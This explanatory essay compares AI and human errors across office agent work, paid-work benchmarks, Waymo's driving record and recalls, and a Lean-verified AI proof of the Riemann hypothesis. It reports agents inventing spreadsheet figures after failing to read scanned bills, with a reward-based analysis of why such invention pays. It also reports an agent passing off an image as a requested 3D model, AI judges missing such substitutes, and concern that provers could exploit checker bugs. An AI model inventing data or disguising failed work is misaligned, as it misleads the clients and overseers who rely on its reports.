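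People had trouble with the bills too. One freelancer tried to write a program to read them, got poor results and gave up, but the client could see that the work was missing. Wang and colleagues report no case of a person inventing data. But they examined the human errors less closely and had picked freelancers with good client ratings, so the study can't show how often office workers in general invent data.

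Other agent errors look more like human ones. In 37.5% of data analysis cases, agents made calculation errors, probably because they had assumed something the instructions didn't say, as a new employee in a hurry might. The freelancers often reread the instructions partway through, perhaps because they couldn't remember every detail. If so, their limited memory led to a habit that prevents mistakes.

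People also invent data, as some employees do when they fake expense claims and some scientists do when they fake results. But the agent invented figures after having trouble with a scanned image. That trouble was specific to machines, and a competent bookkeeper wouldn't invent figures merely because the real ones were in a scan.

Training is the most likely reason for that next step. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers may encourage invention by rewarding an agent for producing an output without checking how it got there. Suppose a result that looks right earns 1 point, an honest report of failure earns 0, and an invention that the grader detects costs *c* points. If the grader detects inventions with probability *d*, inventing earns on average

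$$(1-d) - dc$$

which is above zero whenever *d* is less than 1/(1 + *c*). With no penalty, inventing pays unless the grader catches every case. With a penalty of 9 points, it stops paying once the grader catches more than 10%. An agent could learn to invent data from such rewards even if it had never read about a dishonest person. The study didn't test this by training the same model under different rewards, so it remains a hypothesis.

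The agent did better on the bills when the researchers gave it a record of how a person had done the task. It looked at the bills one at a time and filled in the spreadsheet correctly. Imitating a person's method removed an error in this case, but it didn't help on another task, where the agent couldn't find its way through the folders.

### Paid work in 2026

Newer agents can do much more than those of 2025, including in graphical programs. In its September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of long computer tasks, at about 40 minutes per task. Agents may therefore rely less on code in the future. If they do, they will look more like human office workers, but mainly because companies designed office software for people.

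Several tests measure how well AI does work that people are paid for. The tasks in OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) come from 44 occupations and take an expert seven hours on average. Experts compare an AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, according to the research group Epoch AI.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI on actual freelance projects, such as making a 3D model or an animated advertisement, and puts the median project at 11.5 hours of human work. A project counts as automated if human evaluators judge the AI's version at least as good as the professional's and think a reasonable client would accept it. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* describes a test of 122 computer-graded professional tasks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Epoch tested models on its own staff's work.

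| Test | What the score measures | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Comparisons with a professional's work | 83% (GPT-5.4) | March 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | Projects a client would accept | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) | July 2026 |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Tasks fully completed | 45.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon) | Autumn 2026 |
| Epoch's staff tasks | Average marks | 65% (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) | October 2026 |

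The GDPval figure comes from Argus Report, a news site, and is already old. EconoTimes (2026) reported in October that OpenAI gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch's test had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch has since run it on newer models, and Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

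The scores differ so much partly because the benchmarks test different kinds of work. Most GDPval tasks call for a document, spreadsheet or presentation, while a Remote Labor Index project may need a video or a working 3D model. A client also rejects work that is nearly right. Gemini 4 Carbon earned 77.4% of the available credit on Agents' Last Exam, which means it averaged about 58% even on the tasks it failed.

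Progress has been quick. Less than a year before Fable 5 scored 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index, the best score was 2.5%. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found steady improvement across most kinds of work rather than sudden jumps in a few, based on more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers of AI's performance on over 6,000 text tasks.

AI agents sometimes fail Remote Labor Index projects in ways that few professionals would. In early results, a house's design might change from one 3D view to the next. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows that when a project asked for realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. So agents in 2026 still sometimes present a substitute as the work requested.

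An AI judge often missed such problems. The researchers built the judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about earlier models, but it then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. To catch the fake bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it, and AI judges use 3D software as badly as AI workers do.

AI did not fail most on the projects that took people longest. Current models can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. An employer therefore can't predict where an AI will fail by asking which jobs its staff find hard. The failures are also becoming harder to describe. Mollick (2026) says in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the remaining gaps are no longer mainly simple errors or made-up facts.

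### What "all human jobs" adds

Even a perfect score on all these tests would not mean that AI could do every job. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are well defined and fairly self-contained. The Remote Labor Index also excludes physical labour and direct contact with clients. Much of the remaining work involves physical objects or other people, and it could support the necessity claim more strongly than office work does.

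Physical work mostly doesn't require simulating or predicting people. A plumbing joint has to be watertight, whether a person or a robot tightens it. A robot plumber has to fit under sinks and handle fittings made for human hands, but that is a reason to copy the human body, not the mind. Developers may train robots on recordings of people because this is convenient, and those robots could pick up people's habits.

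Language models already do fairly well on early tests of such work. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 on a trial version of a test of how well models understand, plan and act in the real world. The company is adding harder tasks. A good score doesn't show that a robot can do a physical job such as replacing a boiler.

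Physical work near people requires predicting their movements, but not imitating them. A care worker who lifts a patient has to anticipate a flinch, and a driverless car has to predict whether a pedestrian will step into the road.

**Work that depends on understanding colleagues or clients** requires prediction at almost every step. Suppose a client asks for "last quarter's sales", and an agent thinks there is an 80% chance this means the calendar quarter and a 20% chance it means the company's financial quarter. If redoing the report costs $100, assuming the calendar quarter costs $20 on average, so the agent should check with the client if doing so costs less than $20. The agent can make this decision with a good estimate of what the client means, without having to think like the client.

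Teachers need to predict mistakes. A pupil who writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 has probably added the top numbers and the bottom numbers separately. A good teacher recognises this rule and can predict that the pupil will answer 2/7 for 1/3 + 1/4, while still knowing that the correct answers are 5/6 and 7/12. Managers, salespeople and therapists likewise have to anticipate reactions they may not share. Post-training makes models slightly worse at predicting people, which could be a real disadvantage in these jobs.

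Defenders of the necessity claim could reply that the best way to predict people is to simulate them. A negotiator may imagine being the other side, and an AI might run something similar internally. This is the most plausible version of the claim, because an AI that does every job probably needs a detailed model of people. But that model can be one part of a larger system that uses the model's output only to forecast what someone else will do. Such a system can predict the pupil's wrong answer of 2/5 without putting 2/5 in the answer key. The risk is that the system gives a forecast of what people would say as its own answer, as when a language model repeats a myth to someone who wanted the truth.

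**Some customers want a person to do the work**, however skilled an AI is. A reader may want a memoir by someone who lived through the events, and a grieving family may want a priest who will also die one day. An AI that imitated the author or priest perfectly would satisfy them only as long as they didn't know it was an AI. An emulation of the author would be a harder case because it would remember the author's life, and readers might disagree about whether that was enough.

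Customers who ask for a person sometimes want authority or accountability. A bank customer may want someone with the authority to cancel a charge, and the bank could give an AI that authority. A patient may want a surgeon who can lose their licence for negligence. If legislators and insurers made a company answer for an AI surgeon's mistakes, some patients would accept an AI surgeon. These customers aren't asking for a worker who makes human errors, though a few jobs do require workers to act out mistakes.

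## Driving: fewer crashes than people, and different mistakes

Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 US cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). On city streets its cars crash far less often than human drivers do. Yet in November 2026 Waymo recalled its whole fleet over mistakes that most human drivers would avoid, such as trying to overtake police cars that were deliberately holding back traffic.

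### From sensors to steering

A driverless car repeats three steps many times a second:

1. **Perceive.** Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, scan the surroundings. Software combines their readings into a picture of nearby objects and their speeds, and compares it with a detailed map that Waymo made in advance.
2. **Predict.** Neural networks estimate where each road user might go next. For a cyclist approaching a parked van, they might give a 70% chance of pulling out around it and a 30% chance of stopping.
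3. **Plan.** The software proposes several paths for the car and picks one that makes progress while keeping clear of where others are likely to be.

The prediction step relies heavily on imitation. In 2023 Waymo researchers described MotionLM, a network that breaks recorded movements into small pieces and learns to predict the next piece from the earlier ones, much as a language model predicts text. Such a network has to learn bad driving as well as good so that the car can foresee someone running a red light and brake in time, but the car can use those predictions without running red lights itself.

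### Why copying drivers was not enough

Copying people works less well for planning. In 2018, Waymo researchers Mayank Bansal, Alex Krizhevsky and Abhijit Ogale trained a network called ChauffeurNet to choose a car's path by imitating human drivers. They used about 30 million examples, or roughly 60 days of continuous driving. The network managed simple situations, but when it had to steer around a parked car on a narrow street, it got stuck or hit the car.

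One cause was that good drivers rarely drift towards the kerb, so the recordings contained few examples of how to steer back. A small steering error could put the car in a position the recordings rarely covered, where the network would make a larger error.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell had shown in 2010 how quickly such errors can build up. Suppose an imitator has a small probability ε of going wrong at each step, and never recovers once it has gone wrong. Over *T* steps, the expected number of bad steps is about

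$$\frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

as long as ε*T* is small. If it recovered immediately, the number would be only ε*T*. With ε at 1 in 10,000 and a drive of 1,000 steps, that is nearly 50 bad steps instead of 0.1. The human drivers in the recordings didn't make these mistakes, so an imitator can fail in ways that the people it copied did not.

The ChauffeurNet researchers altered some recordings so that the car began off course and then returned to its path. They also penalised the network for collisions and for leaving the road. The network could still do well in training by continuing the car's recent movement. It might then learn to brake at a stop sign because the car was already slowing, without learning anything about the sign. The researchers discouraged this by randomly hiding the recent movement during training.

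Yiren Lu and colleagues at Waymo gave a 2022 paper the title *Imitation Is Not Enough*. They trained a network on more than 100,000 miles of human driving in cities and combined imitation with reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions in simulation and learns from rewards. In simplified form, training maximised

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{total reward}] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\log \pi(a_{\text{human}} \mid s)]$$

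The first term rewards the network for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The second rewards it for giving a high probability to the human driver's action in situation *s*, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Imitation alone did well in easy situations that the recordings covered. In the most difficult situations, the combined method had over 38% fewer failures than imitation alone.

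In December 2025 Waymo described its current system as a single large model that it adapts to drive, simulate traffic and judge driving. When driving, one part of the system combines sensor readings quickly, while a slower part, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire, and the car should consider another route even though the lane beside the fire may be physically clear. Another part predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths, and separate software checks those paths.

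The system also learns from its own driving. The judging model picks out poor driving from driverless trips, and Waymo trains the system on improved versions of those moments. Waymo tests the retrained driver in simulation before putting it on the road.

Human driving is therefore a starting point that later training changes, like the human text that language models first learn from. Waymo hasn't published how much of its cars' final behaviour comes from human driving and how much from later training, so we can't trace a particular mistake to the human drivers in its data.

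### The record through June 2026

Waymo's safety page covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Compared with average human drivers covering the same distance in those areas, its cars had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. They also had 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, and 82% fewer that caused any reported injury. All the figures include crashes that were someone else's fault.

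The 95% figure means about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. A count that small depends partly on chance. Even if the human figure is exactly right, 3 crashes are consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from about 85% to 99%, which is a very large improvement even at the low end.

To calculate the human figure, Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and estimates of how far people drive in each area. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They then adjust for where in each city Waymo's cars drive. Suppose people have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If Waymo's cars do 60% of their driving downtown, the fair comparison is

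$$0.6 \times 6 + 0.4 \times 2 = 4.4$$

Without this adjustment, a driverless car exactly as safe as a person would appear to crash 57% more often.

The researchers also allow for crashes that nobody reports to the police. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so the researchers count every 100 reported crashes as about 147. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. They don't adjust the figures on serious-injury crashes or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

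The percentages also depend on how dangerous each city's human drivers are. Waymo's injury crash rate is fairly similar across cities, at 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco but 65% in Los Angeles.

Companies have to report these crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check the crash counts, but the mileage comes from Waymo. Quartz, summarising a Los Angeles Times report on slightly earlier figures, notes that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance and that critics want more independent evaluations. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher quoted by Waymo (2026), thinks the consistency of the results across locations helps support the conclusions.

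The record is weakest on fatal crashes because they are so rare. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every traffic death, so even 271 million miles would involve only three or four deaths at the national average, too few to compare death rates precisely. The human benchmark also excludes freeways, where some of Waymo's most serious recent mistakes happened.

### Which crashes became rarer

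Waymo's software has fewer crashes than human drivers, but the reduction varies greatly by type of crash, whereas we might expect an unusually careful person to have fewer crashes of every kind in roughly the same proportions. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's safety researchers, sorted crashes over 56.7 million miles into 11 types. Among crashes between vehicles at intersections, those that caused an injury were 96% rarer for Waymo than for human drivers (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and those that set off an airbag were 91% rarer. No type of crash was significantly more common for Waymo.

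The company's figures through June 2026 cover nearly five times that distance and show the same fall in crashes at intersections. The table gives the number of crashes with a reported injury.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
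| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear crashes would make up about a sixth of human drivers' injury crashes, but make up nearly half of Waymo's. The table doesn't show which vehicle hit the other, so we can't conclude that Waymo's cars are especially bad at keeping their distance. A car waiting at a red light can do little about a driver who hits it from behind, so human drivers' errors probably caused some of Waymo's remaining crashes.

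### The human mistakes that disappear

A computer doesn't drink, fall asleep or look at a phone. At 30 miles per hour, a driver who glances at a message for two seconds travels 88 feet without watching the road. Waymo's sensors cover all directions throughout the trip.

About 30% of US traffic deaths happen in crashes involving a drunk driver. If the same share of serious-injury crashes involved one, preventing all of those would still leave 70%. Waymo has about 5% as many serious crashes as the benchmark, so being sober explains only part of its advantage. Constant attention, lower speeds and more cautious driving may explain much of the rest, though the crash figures don't show how much each contributes.

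The benchmark averages over all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a sober, rested and attentive driver. Such a driver would crash less often than average, and Waymo's lead over them is probably smaller.

Some crashes are hard for any driver to avoid. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. Waymo said the child had run out from behind a large parked car, and that the Waymo car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact. Two federal agencies opened investigations. A machine can react faster than a person when a child appears suddenly, but neither can see through a parked car. Either may avoid such a crash by slowing down near schools, so the fact that the child was hidden doesn't show whether the car drove well.

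### The mistakes that appear

Most of Waymo's recalls in 2026 concern situations where the usual layout or rules of the road have changed. Because Waymo owns the vehicles, a recall usually means new software or limits on where the cars may drive.

| Recall | Vehicles | Mistake | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 3,791 | Slowing but not stopping for a flooded lane | Limits on where and when the cars drive |
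| June | 3,871 | Driving at speed into freeway construction zones | New software in all cars by 29 June |
| November | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes | Freeway driving suspended, repair in development |
| November | 4,488 | Failing to stay stopped for police hand signals | New software in all cars by 6 November |

The flood recall followed a single event on 20 April. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The car had detected the hazard, at least in part, but responded wrongly.

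People make this mistake too. More than half of flood drownings in the United States happen when someone drives into dangerous water. It is unclear from the recall notice whether the software learned its response from human driving, so it could have learned the error from people or share it with them by coincidence.

The construction zone mistakes look less human. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six incidents in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which Waymo cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. According to the notice, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or it may have put avoiding other freeway hazards first. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area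 cars, as saying it "started freaking out" near the merge.

Human drivers also enter construction zones by mistake, and neither recall notice compares Waymo's rate with theirs. But a person who sees a row of cones usually understands that somebody has closed the lane, even if a car could fit between two of them.

The problem returned in October. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from the new notice that Waymo cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None involved a collision or injury. By June, Waymo's cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, they would have driven about 23 million miles in these 40 days, with roughly one known incident per 2 million miles. The rate per freeway mile must be higher, because the cars do most of their driving on other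 roads.

Another incident on 6 November involved a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave slowly across every lane to hold traffic back. The Waymo car tried to get past. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being confused by a rolling roadblock after moving to California, but slowing down because police swerving with their lights on obviously didn't want anyone to pass. Hogan argues that driving is "a social behavior" as well as a matter of rules, since drivers wave each other through and work out who goes first when the traffic lights fail.

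The hand-signal recall fits this argument. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would normally remember that the officer was still there and wait for the next signal.

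These cases give the necessity claim a little support, because a driver needs to understand what police officers and road workers intend. That requires a good model of people, as does a teacher's prediction of a pupil's wrong answer, but it doesn't require the driver to get drunk or send text messages.

Human drivers and self-driving software can make the same mistake for different reasons. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). An association of American school transport officials estimates that human drivers illegally pass stopped school buses tens of millions of times a year. Those drivers may be impatient or distracted, but the software was neither, so remedies for impatience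 or distraction would not have fixed it.

### When every car has the same fault

Waymo's cars share the same errors, just as the copies of an emulated accountant in an earlier example would all misread the same tax rule. In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both cars ran the same software, which had wrongly predicted how the towed vehicle would move.

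Shared software doesn't necessarily increase the average number of mistakes, but it makes the number much less predictable. Suppose each of *N* drivers has a probability *p* of misreading a new road sign, and let ρ be the correlation between any two drivers' mistakes. The variance of the number who misread it is

$$Np(1-p)\,\big[1 + (N-1)\rho\big]$$

With 4,488 drivers and a 2% chance of misreading the sign, the expected number of mistakes is about 90. If the drivers err independently, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation is about 9, so the total will usually fall between 70 and 110. If they all succeed or fail together, ρ is 1 and the standard deviation is about 628, because one new sign in 50 misleads every driver and the rest mislead none.

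Real cars fall between these extremes. They approach the sign from different angles and in different light, and Waymo can stop the fleet after the first few go wrong. But a city that has watched thousands of Waymo cars pass a sign safely has tested one driver many times, rather than thousands of different drivers as it would have with people.

Repairs spread through the fleet in the same way. On the day of the flood incident, Waymo restricted every affected car from driving at times and places where fast roads had a high risk of flooding. In June, it installed the construction zone software throughout the fleet in 13 days. But when one human driver learns that a flooded underpass is deeper than it looks, every other driver still has to find out or be told.

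An incomplete repair also reaches every car. All the cars capable of driverless operation had the June software when they began entering closed lanes again in October. Waymo released another update on 6 November, and three days later three more cars drove into a coned-off closure (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). NHTSA is now investigating whether the school bus repair failed too. Most of the violations under investigation happened after that repair, according to Claims Journal. Training the Go program KataGo against one kind of ring similarly left it vulnerable to slightly different ones.

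Regulators also have to respond to the fleet as a whole, whereas a court can suspend one dangerous driver's licence, because thousands of Waymo cars run the same software. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred all of the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department acted after earlier restrictions and repairs had failed to stop the incidents. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets. The California ban will last until the company shows that it has fixed the problem, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

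A second Waymo car would be a poor check on the first, since seven in a row drove into the same closed lane. The June repair instead made it easier for Waymo's remote staff to help a car that has entered a construction zone. These staff may be slower than the software and will sometimes be tired, but they are likely to recognise a closed lane that the cars miss.

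## Mathematics: proofs checked by computer

In mathematics, a computer can check every step of an argument before anyone relies on it, whereas Waymo learns of some of its cars' mistakes only after they happen on the road. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof was far too long for anyone to read, but other mathematicians established within a day that it was correct.

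### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof is written so that a computer can check every step, down to the basic rules of logic. Most mathematicians who write formal proofs use Lean, a programming language that Leo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can build on (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

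Here is a two-line example:

```
theorem swap (a b : ℕ) : a + b = b + a :=
  Nat.add_comm a b
```

The first line states that a + b = b + a for any *a* and *b* in ℕ, the whole numbers from 0 upwards. The second line, the proof, cites a library theorem that n + m = m + n for all *n* and *m*, and tells Lean to put *a* for *n* and *b* for *m*. Lean makes the substitution, compares the result with the first line and accepts the proof. If the second line ended in "b a", the substitution would give b + a = a + b. That is also true, but it isn't what the first line states, so Lean would reject the proof.

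A long proof consists of many such steps, and a small program called the kernel has to accept all of them. The kernel applies the same rules whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof, and whether they found it by insight or by trying a thousand lines at random. A proof that passes is therefore correct, as long as the kernel works properly.

The kernel has had bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding them in 2026, and that some people worried an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an AI try this unless someone asked it to. As a precaution, mathematicians run important proofs through several independently written checkers. Breitner also built con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof, based on set theory, that it can never accept a proof of a false statement.

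### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function. For numbers *s* greater than 1, this is the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

and mathematicians have a standard way of extending it to complex numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly ½, which limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

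The proof descends from an argument that Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem. To count *N* points, one builds a polynomial that is zero at each of them, *m* times over. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, including repeats, so

$$mN \le D, \quad\text{and therefore}\quad N \le \frac{D}{m}$$

For a given degree, more repeats give a tighter limit on *N*. But mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, and whole numbers have no obvious derivative.

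*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's announcement of the proof. According to the announcement, Alpöge planned to combine two ideas from a simpler problem, and guided Claude to a setting where they might work again. Claude then did much of the hardest work. It suggested imitating the repeated zeros with a chain of constructions called theta lifts, about √X of them for a sum over the numbers up to *X*. Alpöge thought this would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". His timeline covers about six weeks, starting with a related result that OpenAI had published.

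Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the AI. That is plausible, but the evidence is mostly Alpöge's own account.

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper explaining it. Mathematicians usually take months to check a major proof, as Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out. This one took a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified four things:

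1. Experts had carefully vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis.
2. The code compiled without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The theorem it proved was exactly the vetted statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
4. Several proof checkers, including con-leche, accepted the proof.

The formal statement was in Mathlib before the proof existed (*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, 2025), so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have worded it to suit their argument. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a separate check that found the proof assumed no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

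### Did Claude work as a person would?

No person would have written the proof in this form. Hales reports that people spent about 20 work-years on the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, and that the proof is about 500,000 lines long. At that pace, people would need about 680 work-years to write 17 million lines.

But most of the length was unnecessary. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Rubinstein's checks confirmed this version too. An edition laid out for easier reading has about 300,000 lines, still shorter than the Kepler proof. The original length therefore reflects how easily Claude can produce code rather than how much the theorem requires. Alpöge had expected this, and *Human Mathematicians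 Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him as saying "I bet most is unnecessary in the end".

The length of a proof is also a poor guide to whether its ideas are human. In September 2026 Claude wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and it ran to 13 million lines. Andrew Wiles's original proof is 129 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic uses Claude to formalize proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem* (2026). Yet Claude's proof follows a human exposition from 1995, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean.

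The Riemann proof likewise builds on Stepanov's argument and many other published results. Claude therefore relied on human work, unlike AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games. The proof is good evidence that an AI can do outstanding mathematics without copying a mathematician's brain, but not that it could have done so without learning from what mathematicians wrote.

### A sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts

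On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, such as writing a minus instead of a plus. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

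Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but the three that OpenAI withdrew did not. If someone had tried to formalise the faulty argument, Lean would have rejected the step with the wrong sign. Three out of 722 is not the model's error rate, because readers had only had a day to look for mistakes.

Human mathematicians make such slips too. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes the familiar experience of finishing a proof and then finding that a tiny error has undone it. Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, but it had a gap that took him and Richard Taylor about a year to repair. OpenAI's model may have learned to lose signs from reading human writing, but anyone who carries signs through pages of algebra can lose one. The error is therefore weak evidence that AI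 inherits human mistakes.

### How checking separates a worker's errors from the product's

A worker who got one line in a million wrong would leave about 17 errors in 17 million lines, and a single wrong step can ruin a proof. Claude may have made thousands of mistakes while writing the Riemann proof, but Lean would not accept the proof until any that invalidated a step had been corrected or removed.

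Suppose each attempt at a task is wrong with probability *e*, and a check catches a wrong attempt with probability *d* and never rejects a correct one. If the worker keeps trying until an attempt passes, the share of accepted results that are wrong is

$$\frac{e(1-d)}{1-ed}$$

A worker who is wrong 90% of the time will deliver no wrong results if a check catches every error. If the check catches only half of the errors, 5.3% of the delivered results will be wrong even when the worker is wrong only 10% of the time.

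This weakens the two-step argument even for a perfect copy of a person. An emulated mathematician would make sign errors as often as the original did, but if she published only what Lean had accepted, those errors would slow her down without reaching her readers. So to predict the errors in an AI's finished work, we need to know both how the AI thinks and how its work is checked.

The formula also shows the danger of a weak check. If the check catches 99% of errors and the worker is wrong 90% of the time, 8.3% of the results it delivers are still wrong, because repeated attempts give errors more chances to pass. The remaining errors are also the ones the check is bad at catching. If the check is a second AI, these include any errors it shares with the first.

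### What Lean cannot catch

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people wanted. Xena gives an example resembling Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when *n* is at least 3 and all four numbers are in ℕ. Lean accepts this as a meaningful statement, but it is false because ℕ includes 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Nobody could prove that version, so the mistake would probably come to light. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is worse. If someone accidentally requires *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number qualifies, and Lean will accept a trivial proof because there are no cases to check.

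A definition can also mean something other than its author intended. When Lean subtracts 5 from 3 in the natural numbers, the answer is 0, because the natural numbers don't include negatives. If a company defined profit this way, as income minus costs, it could prove that none of its branches had made a loss even if some had.

Such mistakes are hard to find when a statement depends on many definitions. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof works, presumably because a wrong definition would have made the theorem false. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's manuscripts, the code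 didn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

Sometimes the original problem is unclear. Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of some of them. An AI doing this job would need a good idea of what Erdős meant, just as a driverless car needs to understand what a police officer wants.

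Lean doesn't check whether anyone understands a proof, either. Rubinstein has used AI to help draft a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof, but it still rests on 13 hypotheses that the guide does not prove outright. Explaining results to others is a large part of a mathematician's job, and a proof can pass every checker without explaining its result.

### Which jobs have checks this strong

Few jobs have anything as strong as a formal proof, and even those that do can check only part of the work.

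| Work | Available check | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, some software and chip design | Formal proof | A wrong statement of what people want |
| Factoring numbers, drawing up timetables | Testing the answer against every requirement | A requirement that nobody wrote down |
| Most programming | Tests on selected inputs | Failures on other inputs |
| Bookkeeping | Totals that must balance and match bank records | A payment for goods that never arrived |
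| Medical diagnosis | Laboratory tests and second opinions | A mistake that both doctors make |
| Therapy, management | Opinions, and results that come late | Most mistakes |

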